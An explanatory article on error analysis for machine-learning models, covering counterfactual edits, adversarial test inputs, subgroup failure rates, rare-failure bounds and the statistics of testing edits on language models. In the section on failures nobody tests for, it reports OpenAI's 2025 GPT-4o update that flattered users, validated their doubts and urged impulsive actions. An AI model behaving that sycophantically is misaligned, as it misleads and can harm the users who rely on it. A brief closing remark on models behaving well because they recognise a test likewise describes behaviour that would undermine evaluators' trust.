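# Adversarial and counterfactual analysis in error analysis: finding the inputs on which a model fails before deployment

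## What error analysis is, and which failures an ordinary test set hides

Error analysis is the study of when, how and why a machine-learning model gives wrong or unwanted outputs, with the aim of correcting them. A benchmark score of 90% gives the share of right answers, but not which inputs the model got wrong or whether they have anything in common. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's wrong answer to a reasoning question may come from weak reasoning, a formatting slip, a miscalculation or a mistake in the dataset. Each of these affects the score in the same way but needs a different fix.

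Much of error analysis involves sorting through failures that have already turned up. Developers also construct new inputs before release, when a failure affects only a test run. They edit an input to see which feature caused an error, or they search for inputs that the model gets wrong.

A lender's credit model might take an application (income, debts, employment, address, gender) and output "approve" or "refuse". The output should change with income, since someone who could not repay a loan on £30,000 a year may be able to on £45,000, but it should not change with gender. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, explains that gender-based underwriting counts as illegal disparate treatment under US law. It also concludes that a model with no gender column can still produce sizeable gaps between men and women.

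The developers of such a model usually start with a held-out test set: examples from the same source as the training data, which they keep out of training and use to measure average performance. For the lender that might be a few thousand past applications with known outcomes. A group is a subset of inputs that a stated rule picks out, such as "self-employed applicants under 30", and for which the developers compute the failure rate separately. (Software tools often call it a cohort or a slice.)

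A counterfactual variant is a copy of an input with only one chosen feature changed. If a tester changes only the gender on an application and gets a different output, then gender affected that decision. If the tester doubles the income on every refused application and no output changes, the model is failing to respond to a feature that should matter.

An adversarial input is one that somebody constructs or selects because the model is likely to fail on it. That person need not be an attacker. If a tester at the lender suspects that the model mishandles irregular pay and writes twenty applications with irregular pay, those applications are adversarial inputs.

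Even the gender edit is harder than it looks. With language models, testers often make it by changing the applicant's name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) added names that signal race and gender to name-free profiles for hiring, lending and triage, keeping everything else identical. Earlier audits like this disagree, with some finding favouritism toward women and minorities and others finding penalties, and the paper suggests that the format of the audit accounts for much of the disagreement. With tabular data, the edit can produce an implausible applicant. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that segregation ties race to postcode, so changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode can describe a person who hardly exists in the population.

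### Variants for testing and explanations for people

Testers use counterfactual variants, which are sometimes confused with counterfactual explanations, such as those a lender might give an applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations. In its loan example, the lender tells a refused applicant that the reason was an income of £30,000 and that £45,000 would have brought an offer. The applicant can use this to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what would have to change next time.

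European law has since moved some way toward the idea. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation, and merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court said it could be appropriate to state how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

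In a counterfactual test, the tester chooses an edit to the input and checks the output, whereas the writer of a counterfactual explanation chooses an output and looks for an edit that produces it. Wachter and colleagues note a related contrast with fairness research, where a model passes if its decision stays the same after a change of race or sex, whereas in their explanations the decision changes by definition.

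Yet one and the same search can supply both. Given an input x, a trained model f and a desired output y′, the search looks for a new input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand term shrinks as the model's output approaches the desired one, y′. The right-hand term, the distance d, shrinks as x′ approaches the original input. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Researchers working on image classifiers had long used similar methods to find tiny changes to a picture that flip its label, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) likewise presents counterfactuals and these altered pictures as solutions to a single optimisation problem.

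*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how strictly the new input must stay close to the original. For the credit model, the relevant difference is the true label. Suppose the search starts from a refused application and finds that the model would approve it with an income of £45,000. The correct answer has plausibly changed along with the output, so the lender has an explanation to send. If the search instead changes the output by changing only the applicant's gender, the correct answer is still the same, so the tester has found a failure. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to know what the correct answer should be for the changed application.

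Wachter and colleagues ran the search on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. At first the search gave race meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so they restricted it to the two values in the data. In their examples, the search then changed every Black student's race to white and left white students' race unchanged, which is evidence that the network treated those students differently because of race. Whether this is illegal discrimination is a separate question. A search that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because the search finds only some of the features that a decision depends on.

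### Failures that disappear into the average

The total failure rate is the sum of each group's failure rate times its share of the inputs, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose seasonal workers make up 2% of the lender's applicants, and the model is wrong about half of them but only 4% of everyone else. The total is 4.9%, less than one percentage point above the 4% it would be if the model did as well on seasonal workers as on the others. Now suppose a new version is wrong about 60% of seasonal workers and 3% of everyone else. The total falls to 4.1%, so the developers record an improvement even though the model has become worse for seasonal workers.

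Real data can be more lopsided than that. Besmira Nushi (2021), in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, demonstrated a Microsoft tool on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's overall error rate was 23.65%. The tool repeatedly splits the data on the features that best separate errors from successes, and it found an error rate of 96.77% among married people with capital gains above 4,401 and more than 12 years of education. The model was deliberately tiny, so its error rates mean little for a serious system. The tool also reports each group's share of all errors, which is often more useful than the group's error rate for deciding where to start.

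A model with a high total score can still fail repeatedly on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by swapping names and numbers. On one template, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one of them, it computed two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For two other small models, on other templates, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. The researchers counted a failure only when most of several repeated answers were wrong, which filters out random slips and makes the clustering sharper. The remaining failures are more worth finding because they recur whenever the same input does.

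A near-perfect score does little to distinguish models. In the same experiments, the failure rates of models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy differed by a factor of up to 2.4. An accuracy of 99.9% means 1,000 failures in a million uses, while 99.999% means 10.

### Gaps that training and test data share

Splitting a test set into groups can reveal a failure only if the test set includes the group on which the model fails. A systematic gap is a kind of input missing from both the training and test data. A model that has learned a wrong rule can still score well if the rule fails only on inputs in that gap.

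The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in response to photo captions, and they took shortcuts. They could contradict a caption about almost any activity by writing that the person was sleeping. Many captions described dogs, so "cat" was another easy contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never saw a premise, so it could not have been judging how the two sentences were related, yet it got 67% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

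*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) describes a gap of this kind. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" are common in contradiction examples but almost never appear in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. For example, the premise "A child is asleep on the sofa" entails the hypothesis "A child is sleeping", but a model that has learned to label anything with "sleeping" as a contradiction gets this pair wrong. Its test accuracy barely drops, because such pairs are so rare in the test set. A bigger test set from the same source would have the same gap, and a breakdown by group wouldn't reveal the error either, because the group "entailment examples containing *sleeping*" is nearly empty.

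Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models that did see the premise, scoring them separately on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right (the easy part) and those it had got wrong (the hard part). The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Since 72.7% is still far above guessing, the model had learned more than the shortcuts, but its overall score overstated how much more. Gardner and colleagues propose one remedy, the contrast set, which is a handful of near-identical inputs around one test example, with edits that usually change the correct answer.

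The problem persisted after 2018. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about images without showing them the images. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test set, without seeing any X-rays, it beat every frontier model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Holding out the test questions had stopped the model from memorising them, but it could still use verbal cues that appeared in both the public and the held-out questions.

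A model can also score well without images because general knowledge is enough to answer some questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish general knowledge from shortcuts in the benchmark, which is to train a text-only model on some of the test questions and see whether it improves on the rest. On two benchmarks that generate questions from templates, it improved by 17.9 and 13.1 points, which suggests that the questions contain learnable shortcuts. On MMMU, a benchmark of specialist knowledge, it learned little, even though GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Neither result proves that a model ignores an image when it has one, but they do mean that the benchmark score cannot show whether it does.

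### Failures too rare for the sample

A test set can be representative and still too small. Let p be the probability that the model fails on one input. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model may still fail once in 1,000 uses. Multiplying that rate by the number of uses gives the number of failures, which at a million uses a day is 1,000 a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method but warns that it is a first approximation, which treats the uses as independent and conditions as fixed.

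| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound, with a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound, or zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that reading 3/n as a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

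The review also applies the rule to subgroups of patients, which is the use that matters for a credit model. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, perhaps 60 concern seasonal workers. The upper bound on the failure rate for those workers is then 3/60, or 5%, regardless of the other 2,940 results.

The tests must be independent and come from the population in question, and both conditions are easy to break. For example, 3,000 rewordings of 30 applications are closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) studies a system that turns plain descriptions into formal engineering models. All 604 of its test cases ended without errors. The paper derives a failure rate below about 0.5% from this result and limits the claim to the population it tested, which is cases from the same mixture of prompts and models.

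A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests, but at a million uses a day it appears about 100 times daily. This is why Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that developers never observed to become prominent after release. They drew 4.2 million continuations of one prompt from a very small story-writing model, and many of their categories at the extremes of reading difficulty remained empty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the same point about scale and proposes forecasting such failures from a smaller set of queries.

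### Failures that nobody tests for

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

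None of the evaluations in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were working on related problems. More data of the kinds OpenAI was already collecting might not have helped, because users who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up.

Other omissions are more mundane and more common. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and had a language model sort them into 17 categories. The second most common category was the missing required element, where an answer leaves out something the question asked for. They found hardly any discussion of it in earlier work, which had concentrated on faulty reasoning and made-up facts. The benchmarks did at least count those failures as wrong answers, whereas a test that checks only whether a reply is harmless will pass a useless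 one.

### From an unseen failure to a retest

Developers also do not repair a failure that nobody has seen. They have not defined a group of inputs for it, so they have no failure rate to report. Without an example, they cannot suspect a particular cause or edit the input to test it. They add no test for the failure to the regression suite, the stored set of tests for past failures that they rerun on every new version, so a later version can make it worse without changing any metric they track.

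Developers can respond quickly once someone notices a failure, as the GPT-4o case shows. Within about a week of the release, OpenAI had identified the failure as sycophancy, restored the previous version, and planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It suspected that several changes had contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This explanation was an early assessment, and restoring the previous version did not test it.

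The lender's full sequence of work might run as follows. If no one has noticed a failure yet, the lender has to start with the search in step 5 to find one.

1. Observe. A loan officer sees that the model has refused a seasonal worker with a spotless repayment record.
2. Suspect a cause. Perhaps the model treats three months without wages as unemployment.
3. Edit. The tester copies the application and spreads the same yearly income evenly over twelve months. If the output changes to "approve", the suspicion gains support.
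4. Build variants. The tester repeats the edit on many applications, settles the right answer for each beforehand, and throws out any that no real person could have submitted.
5. Search. The tester looks for other inputs on which the model fails, including kinds that nobody suspected.
6. Estimate frequency. Two hundred failures from a search give no failure rate, because the search favoured inputs that fail. The lender still needs to know how many real applicants would meet one.
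7. Repair. The developers might add training examples, change how the model represents income, or send such applications to a person.
8. Retest. The developers run the original failures again, then fresh variants that played no part in the repair, then the ordinary test set in case something else has broken. The tests that exposed the failure go into the regression suite.

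## Testing a suspected cause by editing the input

People usually look for the cause of a model's errors by reading some of them and sorting them by what seems to have gone wrong. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten language-processing papers that took this approach. Each paper examined between 50 and 200 errors, with an average of about 85, and these were often less than 5% of the model's errors. If 20 out of 85 errors seem to share a cause, the true share could plausibly be from 16% to 34%.

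A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not settle disagreements about what to count. Wu and colleagues recruited ten people who had built question-answering models and showed them a published error analysis of one such model, BiDAF, which answers questions by selecting a stretch of text from a Wikipedia paragraph. Each participant wrote a search query to find all errors of one type from that analysis, imprecise answer boundaries. On average, they rated the faithfulness of their queries at 4.8 out of 5, yet the queries returned between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at either end, while another accepted any inexact answer with a word-overlap score above 0.7.

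Wu and colleagues propose three principles for avoiding such problems:

1. Define each group of errors by a rule that someone else could run, such as "questions longer than 20 words" instead of "long questions".
2. Apply the rule to the whole dataset, including the inputs that the model gets right.
3. Test the suspected cause by changing the input and checking whether the error goes away.

The Errudite tool has a small query language for defining groups of inputs, and rewrite rules that edit every input in a group at once.

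### The distractor example

One question in BiDAF's test data asks who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The paragraph mentions John Debney, who arranged the theme in 1996, and Murray Gold, who arranged it in 2005. BiDAF answered "John Debney". One might suspect that the model correctly selects a person's name, but that the presence of another name leads it to the wrong person. Four of the ten participants proposed a version of this explanation on their own.

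Wu and colleagues wrote a query for errors that fit the suspicion: the right answer is an entity (a name, date, number or similar), the paragraph contains other entities of the same type, and the model wrongly chose one of that type. The query returned 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total. All of them contain distractors because the query selected for them. To learn whether distractors make errors more likely, one also has to count the questions that BiDAF answered correctly.

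| Questions | Share answered exactly right |
| --- | --- |
| All questions | 68% |
| The right answer is an entity | 80% |
| ... and the paragraph contains others of the same type | 79% |
| ... and the model's answer is of the right type | 88% |

The 79% is the strongest evidence against a general weakness for distractors, since BiDAF does about as well with them as it does on entity questions overall. The 88% shows that when the model chooses an answer of the right type, it usually chooses the correct one. But that figure somewhat overstates the model's ability. Correct answers nearly always have the right type, so counting only answers of that type removes mostly errors, which raises accuracy.

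These percentages don't show what caused the 192 errors, because a model can handle distractors well in general and still be misled by them in particular cases. So Wu and colleagues edited each of the 192 paragraphs, replacing the distractor that BiDAF had chosen with the meaningless symbol "#", and reran the model.

- In 91 cases the model now gave the right answer. With the rest of the paragraph unchanged, the error had depended on the distractor.
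- In 45 cases it chose the same place in the text, which now held only the symbol. The distractor's own wording cannot have been what attracted the model there. The surrounding words may have been.
- In 56 cases it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another entity of the same type. The removed distractor was not the only obstacle. The others may have been enough to mislead the model, or it may have had no idea which entity was right.

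Even the 91 corrections need a comparison, because removing a wrong answer forces the model to choose again, and it will sometimes choose correctly whatever caused the first error. A tester could also remove wrong answers of a different type from the right one. If the model still recovered about half the time, its recovery would have little to do with distractors. And if distractors of this kind did cause all 91 errors, they account for about 2.7% of BiDAF's errors, so they might not be the first thing to fix.

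A cause that looks certain may explain only some of the errors. BiDAF treated "1641-1679" as one word, so it could not select "1679" when that was the right answer. Wu and colleagues wrote a rule that put spaces around the dash. The rule changed 13 inputs that appeared to have this fault. BiDAF then answered 4 correctly, repeated its earlier answer on 5, and gave a new wrong answer on 4.

### Automating the experiment for language models

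Errudite's rewrite rules work well when the inputs are similar and an answer is simply right or wrong. Chatbot conversations are longer and more varied, and people can't write rules for failures they haven't noticed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system in which one language model investigates another in four steps.

1. Sample. The system collects 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts. Most come from real conversations with chatbots, and some runs use transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool.
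2. Screen. An investigator model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether any one response shows the behaviour.
3. Investigate. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects a fresh batch of responses to each. A judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, answers the yes/no question for every response.
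4. Verify. A model reads the record of the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation. The system discards weakly supported ones.

The yes/no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the investigator cannot redefine the failure after seeing which edits worked. A complete investigation costs one to two dollars.

In the main example, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For example, randomNum(10, 2) can return any integer from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, treating "max" as the upper limit. The investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the error and replaced them with "a" and "b", without changing the arithmetic. Only 1 of 30 responses then contained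 the error.

The investigator also tried other edits:

| Version of the prompt | Share of responses with the error |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
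| Original names, with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

Much of the error returned with the names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits. This suggests that Gemma had not merely memorised something about the words "max" and "min", because then any other names should have removed the error. The error also occurred without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code is not a necessary cause.

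### Causes that work together

There is no good way to divide the error between "max" and "min", because either name by itself has little effect and the error becomes common only when both are present. In the table, replacing "min" alone lowers the error rate by 80 percentage points, and replacing "max" alone lowers it by 70. Those reductions add up to 150 points, although the error rate could fall by only 87.

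A tester who had tried only one of these edits would have reported half of the cause as the whole cause. Testing two suspected causes in all four combinations (both present, each one alone, and neither) avoids this mistake. For the seasonal worker whom the lender's model refused, the suspected causes might be three months without wages and a recent change of address. If the model refuses only when both are present, removing either one would change the decision, but neither is the whole cause.

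The opposite case, in which either feature alone is enough to produce a refusal, is harder to detect. A tester who removes one feature at a time will see no change, because the other is still there, and will wrongly conclude that neither causes the refusal. Here too the tester has to remove both at once. Some of the 56 BiDAF cases may be like this, since the edit removed one distractor and left others in the paragraph.

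### Why the same edit needs many responses

BiDAF always gives the same answer to the same input, so Wu and colleagues could run each edited paragraph once. A chatbot normally samples each word at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so its answer to an unchanged prompt can change from right to wrong between runs. Suppose it fails half the time and a tester makes an edit that has no effect. If the tester collects one response before the edit and one after, the first will fail and the second succeed a quarter of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the edit fixed the problem. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes sampling many outputs under each version of the prompt and testing whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

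With the parameter names, the error rate fell from 26/30 to 1/30, a difference of 83 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a difference of this kind is:

0.833 ± 1.96 · √(0.867 · 0.133/30 + 0.033 · 0.967/30) = 0.833 ± 0.138

That gives a range of 70 to 97 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for small samples, because it relies on an approximation that holds only for large ones. In their simulations of a single success rate, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. The formula fails completely at the extremes. If the error had gone from 30 out of 30 to 0 out of 30, the formula would have given an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 60 responses left no uncertainty.

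Bowyer and colleagues recommend an equally easy method, which starts by assuming that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s errors in n responses, the probability distribution for the error rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). For Gemma, this gives Beta(27, 5) with the original names and Beta(2, 30) with the new ones. The analyst then draws a few thousand values from each distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences, which runs from about 61 to 91 percentage points. Renaming the parameters clearly had a large effect, but 30 responses per version are too few to estimate its size precisely.

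Uncertainty matters more for the edits that seemed to do little. The investigator listed the explanatory comment as a refuted hypothesis because the error rate fell only from 87% to 73%. By the same method, the true effect could be anything from a rise of 7 points to a fall of about 32. The investigator also listed the request to find bugs as refuted, although it halved the error rate, with an interval for the fall of roughly 19 to 61 points. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground-truth labels, not the written explanations. They count an edit as effective if it moved the error rate by at least 50 points and ineffective if it moved it by 15 or less.

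### When each input has its own edited copy

The 30 responses to Gemma's original prompt don't pair naturally with the 30 responses to the edited one. But when a tester edits many inputs and runs each version once, each input pairs with its edited copy, and the analysis should use those pairs. If the lender's tester changes the gender on 80 applications, comparing each application with its own copy cancels out most of the variation between applicants.

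McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the output changed. Suppose 9 applications went from "approve" to "refuse" when the tester changed the applicant from a man to a woman, and 2 went the other way. If gender had no systematic effect, each of these 11 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would then be 6.5%. A slightly less cautious version, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 3.9%.

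Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many such methods on samples of fewer than 100 and recommends mid-p for yes/no outcomes. To estimate the size of the effect, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which adds one to each of the two counts before computing the difference. Here the interval runs from just above 0 to 17 percentage points, so the tester has some evidence of an effect against women but very little idea of its size. Arawjo also advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that computes an interval by resampling the data, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly all the small-sample simulations.

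None of these calculations allow for errors by a judge model. Arawjo found that running tests directly on a judge's scores produces false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. On yes/no judgments, the risk fell as agreement rose but did not disappear. Researchers can correct the comparison by having people label a random subset of the outputs and using those labels to estimate the judge's bias. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 such labels.

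For edited inputs, the subset should include outputs from both versions, because an edit can affect the judge as well as the model. The yes/no question in the Gemma investigation asked whether the response treated the "max" parameter as the upper limit. After the renaming, no parameter had that name, so a judge that took the question literally could have answered "no" to a response that still contained the mistake. Given the size of the drop, this probably doesn't explain all of it, but reading the 30 responses by hand would settle the question.

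### Edits that change more than intended

Some of Wu and colleagues' participants worried about side effects of their edits, since it is difficult to change only one thing in a text. In the table above, renaming "min" to "offset" removes a word that suggests a limit, but "offset" also hints at what the parameter does. The neutral names "a" and "b" make a cleaner test. CHIVE gives a model the original and edited prompts, but not the result, and has it flag any edit that changed several things at once. This check removed about 10% of the edits that reached it.

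Side effects are more likely when a language model rewrites a whole passage. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem in reward models, which score other models' responses during training. To test whether a reward model scores cheerful responses higher, a researcher might have a language model rewrite gloomy ones cheerfully, but the rewriting may also fix the grammar or shorten the text. *RATE* adds a second rewrite, back to gloomy. If the first rewrite changed only the mood, the scores should return to their original values, and any remaining gap reveals side effects. Comparing the cheerful rewrite with the gloomy rewrite, instead of with the original, also helps remove these side effects from the estimated effect of mood, since both texts have been through the rewriting model.

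Even a perfectly targeted edit changes the wording, and some models react to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Then they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead. The model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the model is especially sensitive to gender. (A model that changes one medical answer in seven after a paraphrase has a different problem.)

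The paraphrase here is a control edit, a change that should not matter, which shows the tester how much the output changes anyway. It should alter as much text as the edit under test. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. A gender edit would therefore look too harmless if the paraphrase altered much more text than it did, and too damaging if the paraphrase altered much less.

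A paraphrase control is still needed when the model is sampled repeatedly. Yang and colleagues revisited an earlier medical study and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the output by more than it normally varies between responses. In 12 of those 14, the effect no longer stood out when compared with that of paraphrases of similar length.

A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked it with an edit that had to change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked two models whether the patient was male. The models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. They also raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and the fifth was borderline.

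Their method can still be too cautious. If a paraphrase used as the control accidentally changes the meaning, the output should change too, and the edit under test then needs a larger effect to stand out. Counting changed answers can also miss shifts in the model's probabilities. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Changing a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but the model was usually so sure of its answer that the shift did not reverse it.

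### Trying many edits and keeping the best

An investigator trying enough edits will eventually find one that seems to work. If 15 edits have no effect and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 54%, assuming the tests are independent. If a report describes only the edit that seemed to work, readers can't tell how many others were tried.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of edits, so each of the 15 would have to meet a threshold of 0.33%. This is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as they do when every edit is measured against the same original responses. Arawjo recommends less strict corrections for that case. Whichever correction they use, testers should record every edit, including the failures, as CHIVE does.

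It also helps to rerun the edit that had the largest effect and collect fresh responses. The first result was partly luck, because the tester picked it for its size, and the second batch isn't selected that way. The original prompt needs a fresh batch for the same reason. CHIVE flags a behaviour because it appeared often in the first 30 responses, then uses those same 30 as the baseline for every edit. A behaviour that just reached the 30% cut-off will tend to appear less often in a new batch, even with the same prompt. This matters little for Gemma's range error, which appeared in 87% of the first batch and 93% of the responses to the function on its own.

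Karvonen and colleagues repeat the edits before using them as test questions. They describe each edit by its purpose ("change the athlete to a musician") and have a model make the change again, so the wording can differ from the first attempt. About 90% of the results replicated. The check also catches unstable behaviour, such as a story whose heroine's name changes from Sarah to Anna after any small change to the prompt.

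Reproducing a result on one prompt, however many times, supports a claim only about that prompt. In another investigation, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator saw the same substitution with other MATLAB requests, but never with R or JavaScript. These results support the broader claim that the model tends to plot sine waves in MATLAB.

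### Predicting the effect without running the edit

Testers would save effort if they could learn the cause of a failure by asking the model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text and then edit it just enough to change their own answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size. When the researchers told the models to name the key evidence first, the edits more closely matched human judgments of what mattered, but they changed the models' answers less often. An explanation that readers find more convincing can therefore be less reliable evidence of what caused the model's answer.

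CHIVE found a similar case. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools for reading the internal activity of the target model, Gemma-3-27B, could help predict an edit's effect. They gave a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. Some predictors also had one of three tools. Activation oracles answer questions about the internal activity, natural-language autoencoders describe it in words, and sparse autoencoders break it down into labelled features. The score below is the chance that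 the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that works than to one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information given to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
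| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and with different limits on tool use. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. They also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which improved its accuracy on edits that had none but reduced it on the others.

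Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this finding. All three tools read the model's activations, and other kinds of tool may do better. The missing link may be present in the activations but not reach the tools' outputs. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so the best possible score is unknown. A clean edit can reveal the cause of every failure in the test, so anyone with access to the model could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The tools would be most useful where no such edit exists, for instance in finding out whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Poor performance on the easier problem, where a clean edit exists, suggests that the tools would also do poorly on the harder one, but this evidence is indirect.

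The experiment also barred the predictor from changing the model's internal activity, since that would come close to running the edit. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models stories about moral conflicts and added a suggestion that the storyteller was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, though a search of 500 responses found only 113 that openly acknowledged it. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and a search found 4 acknowledgements.

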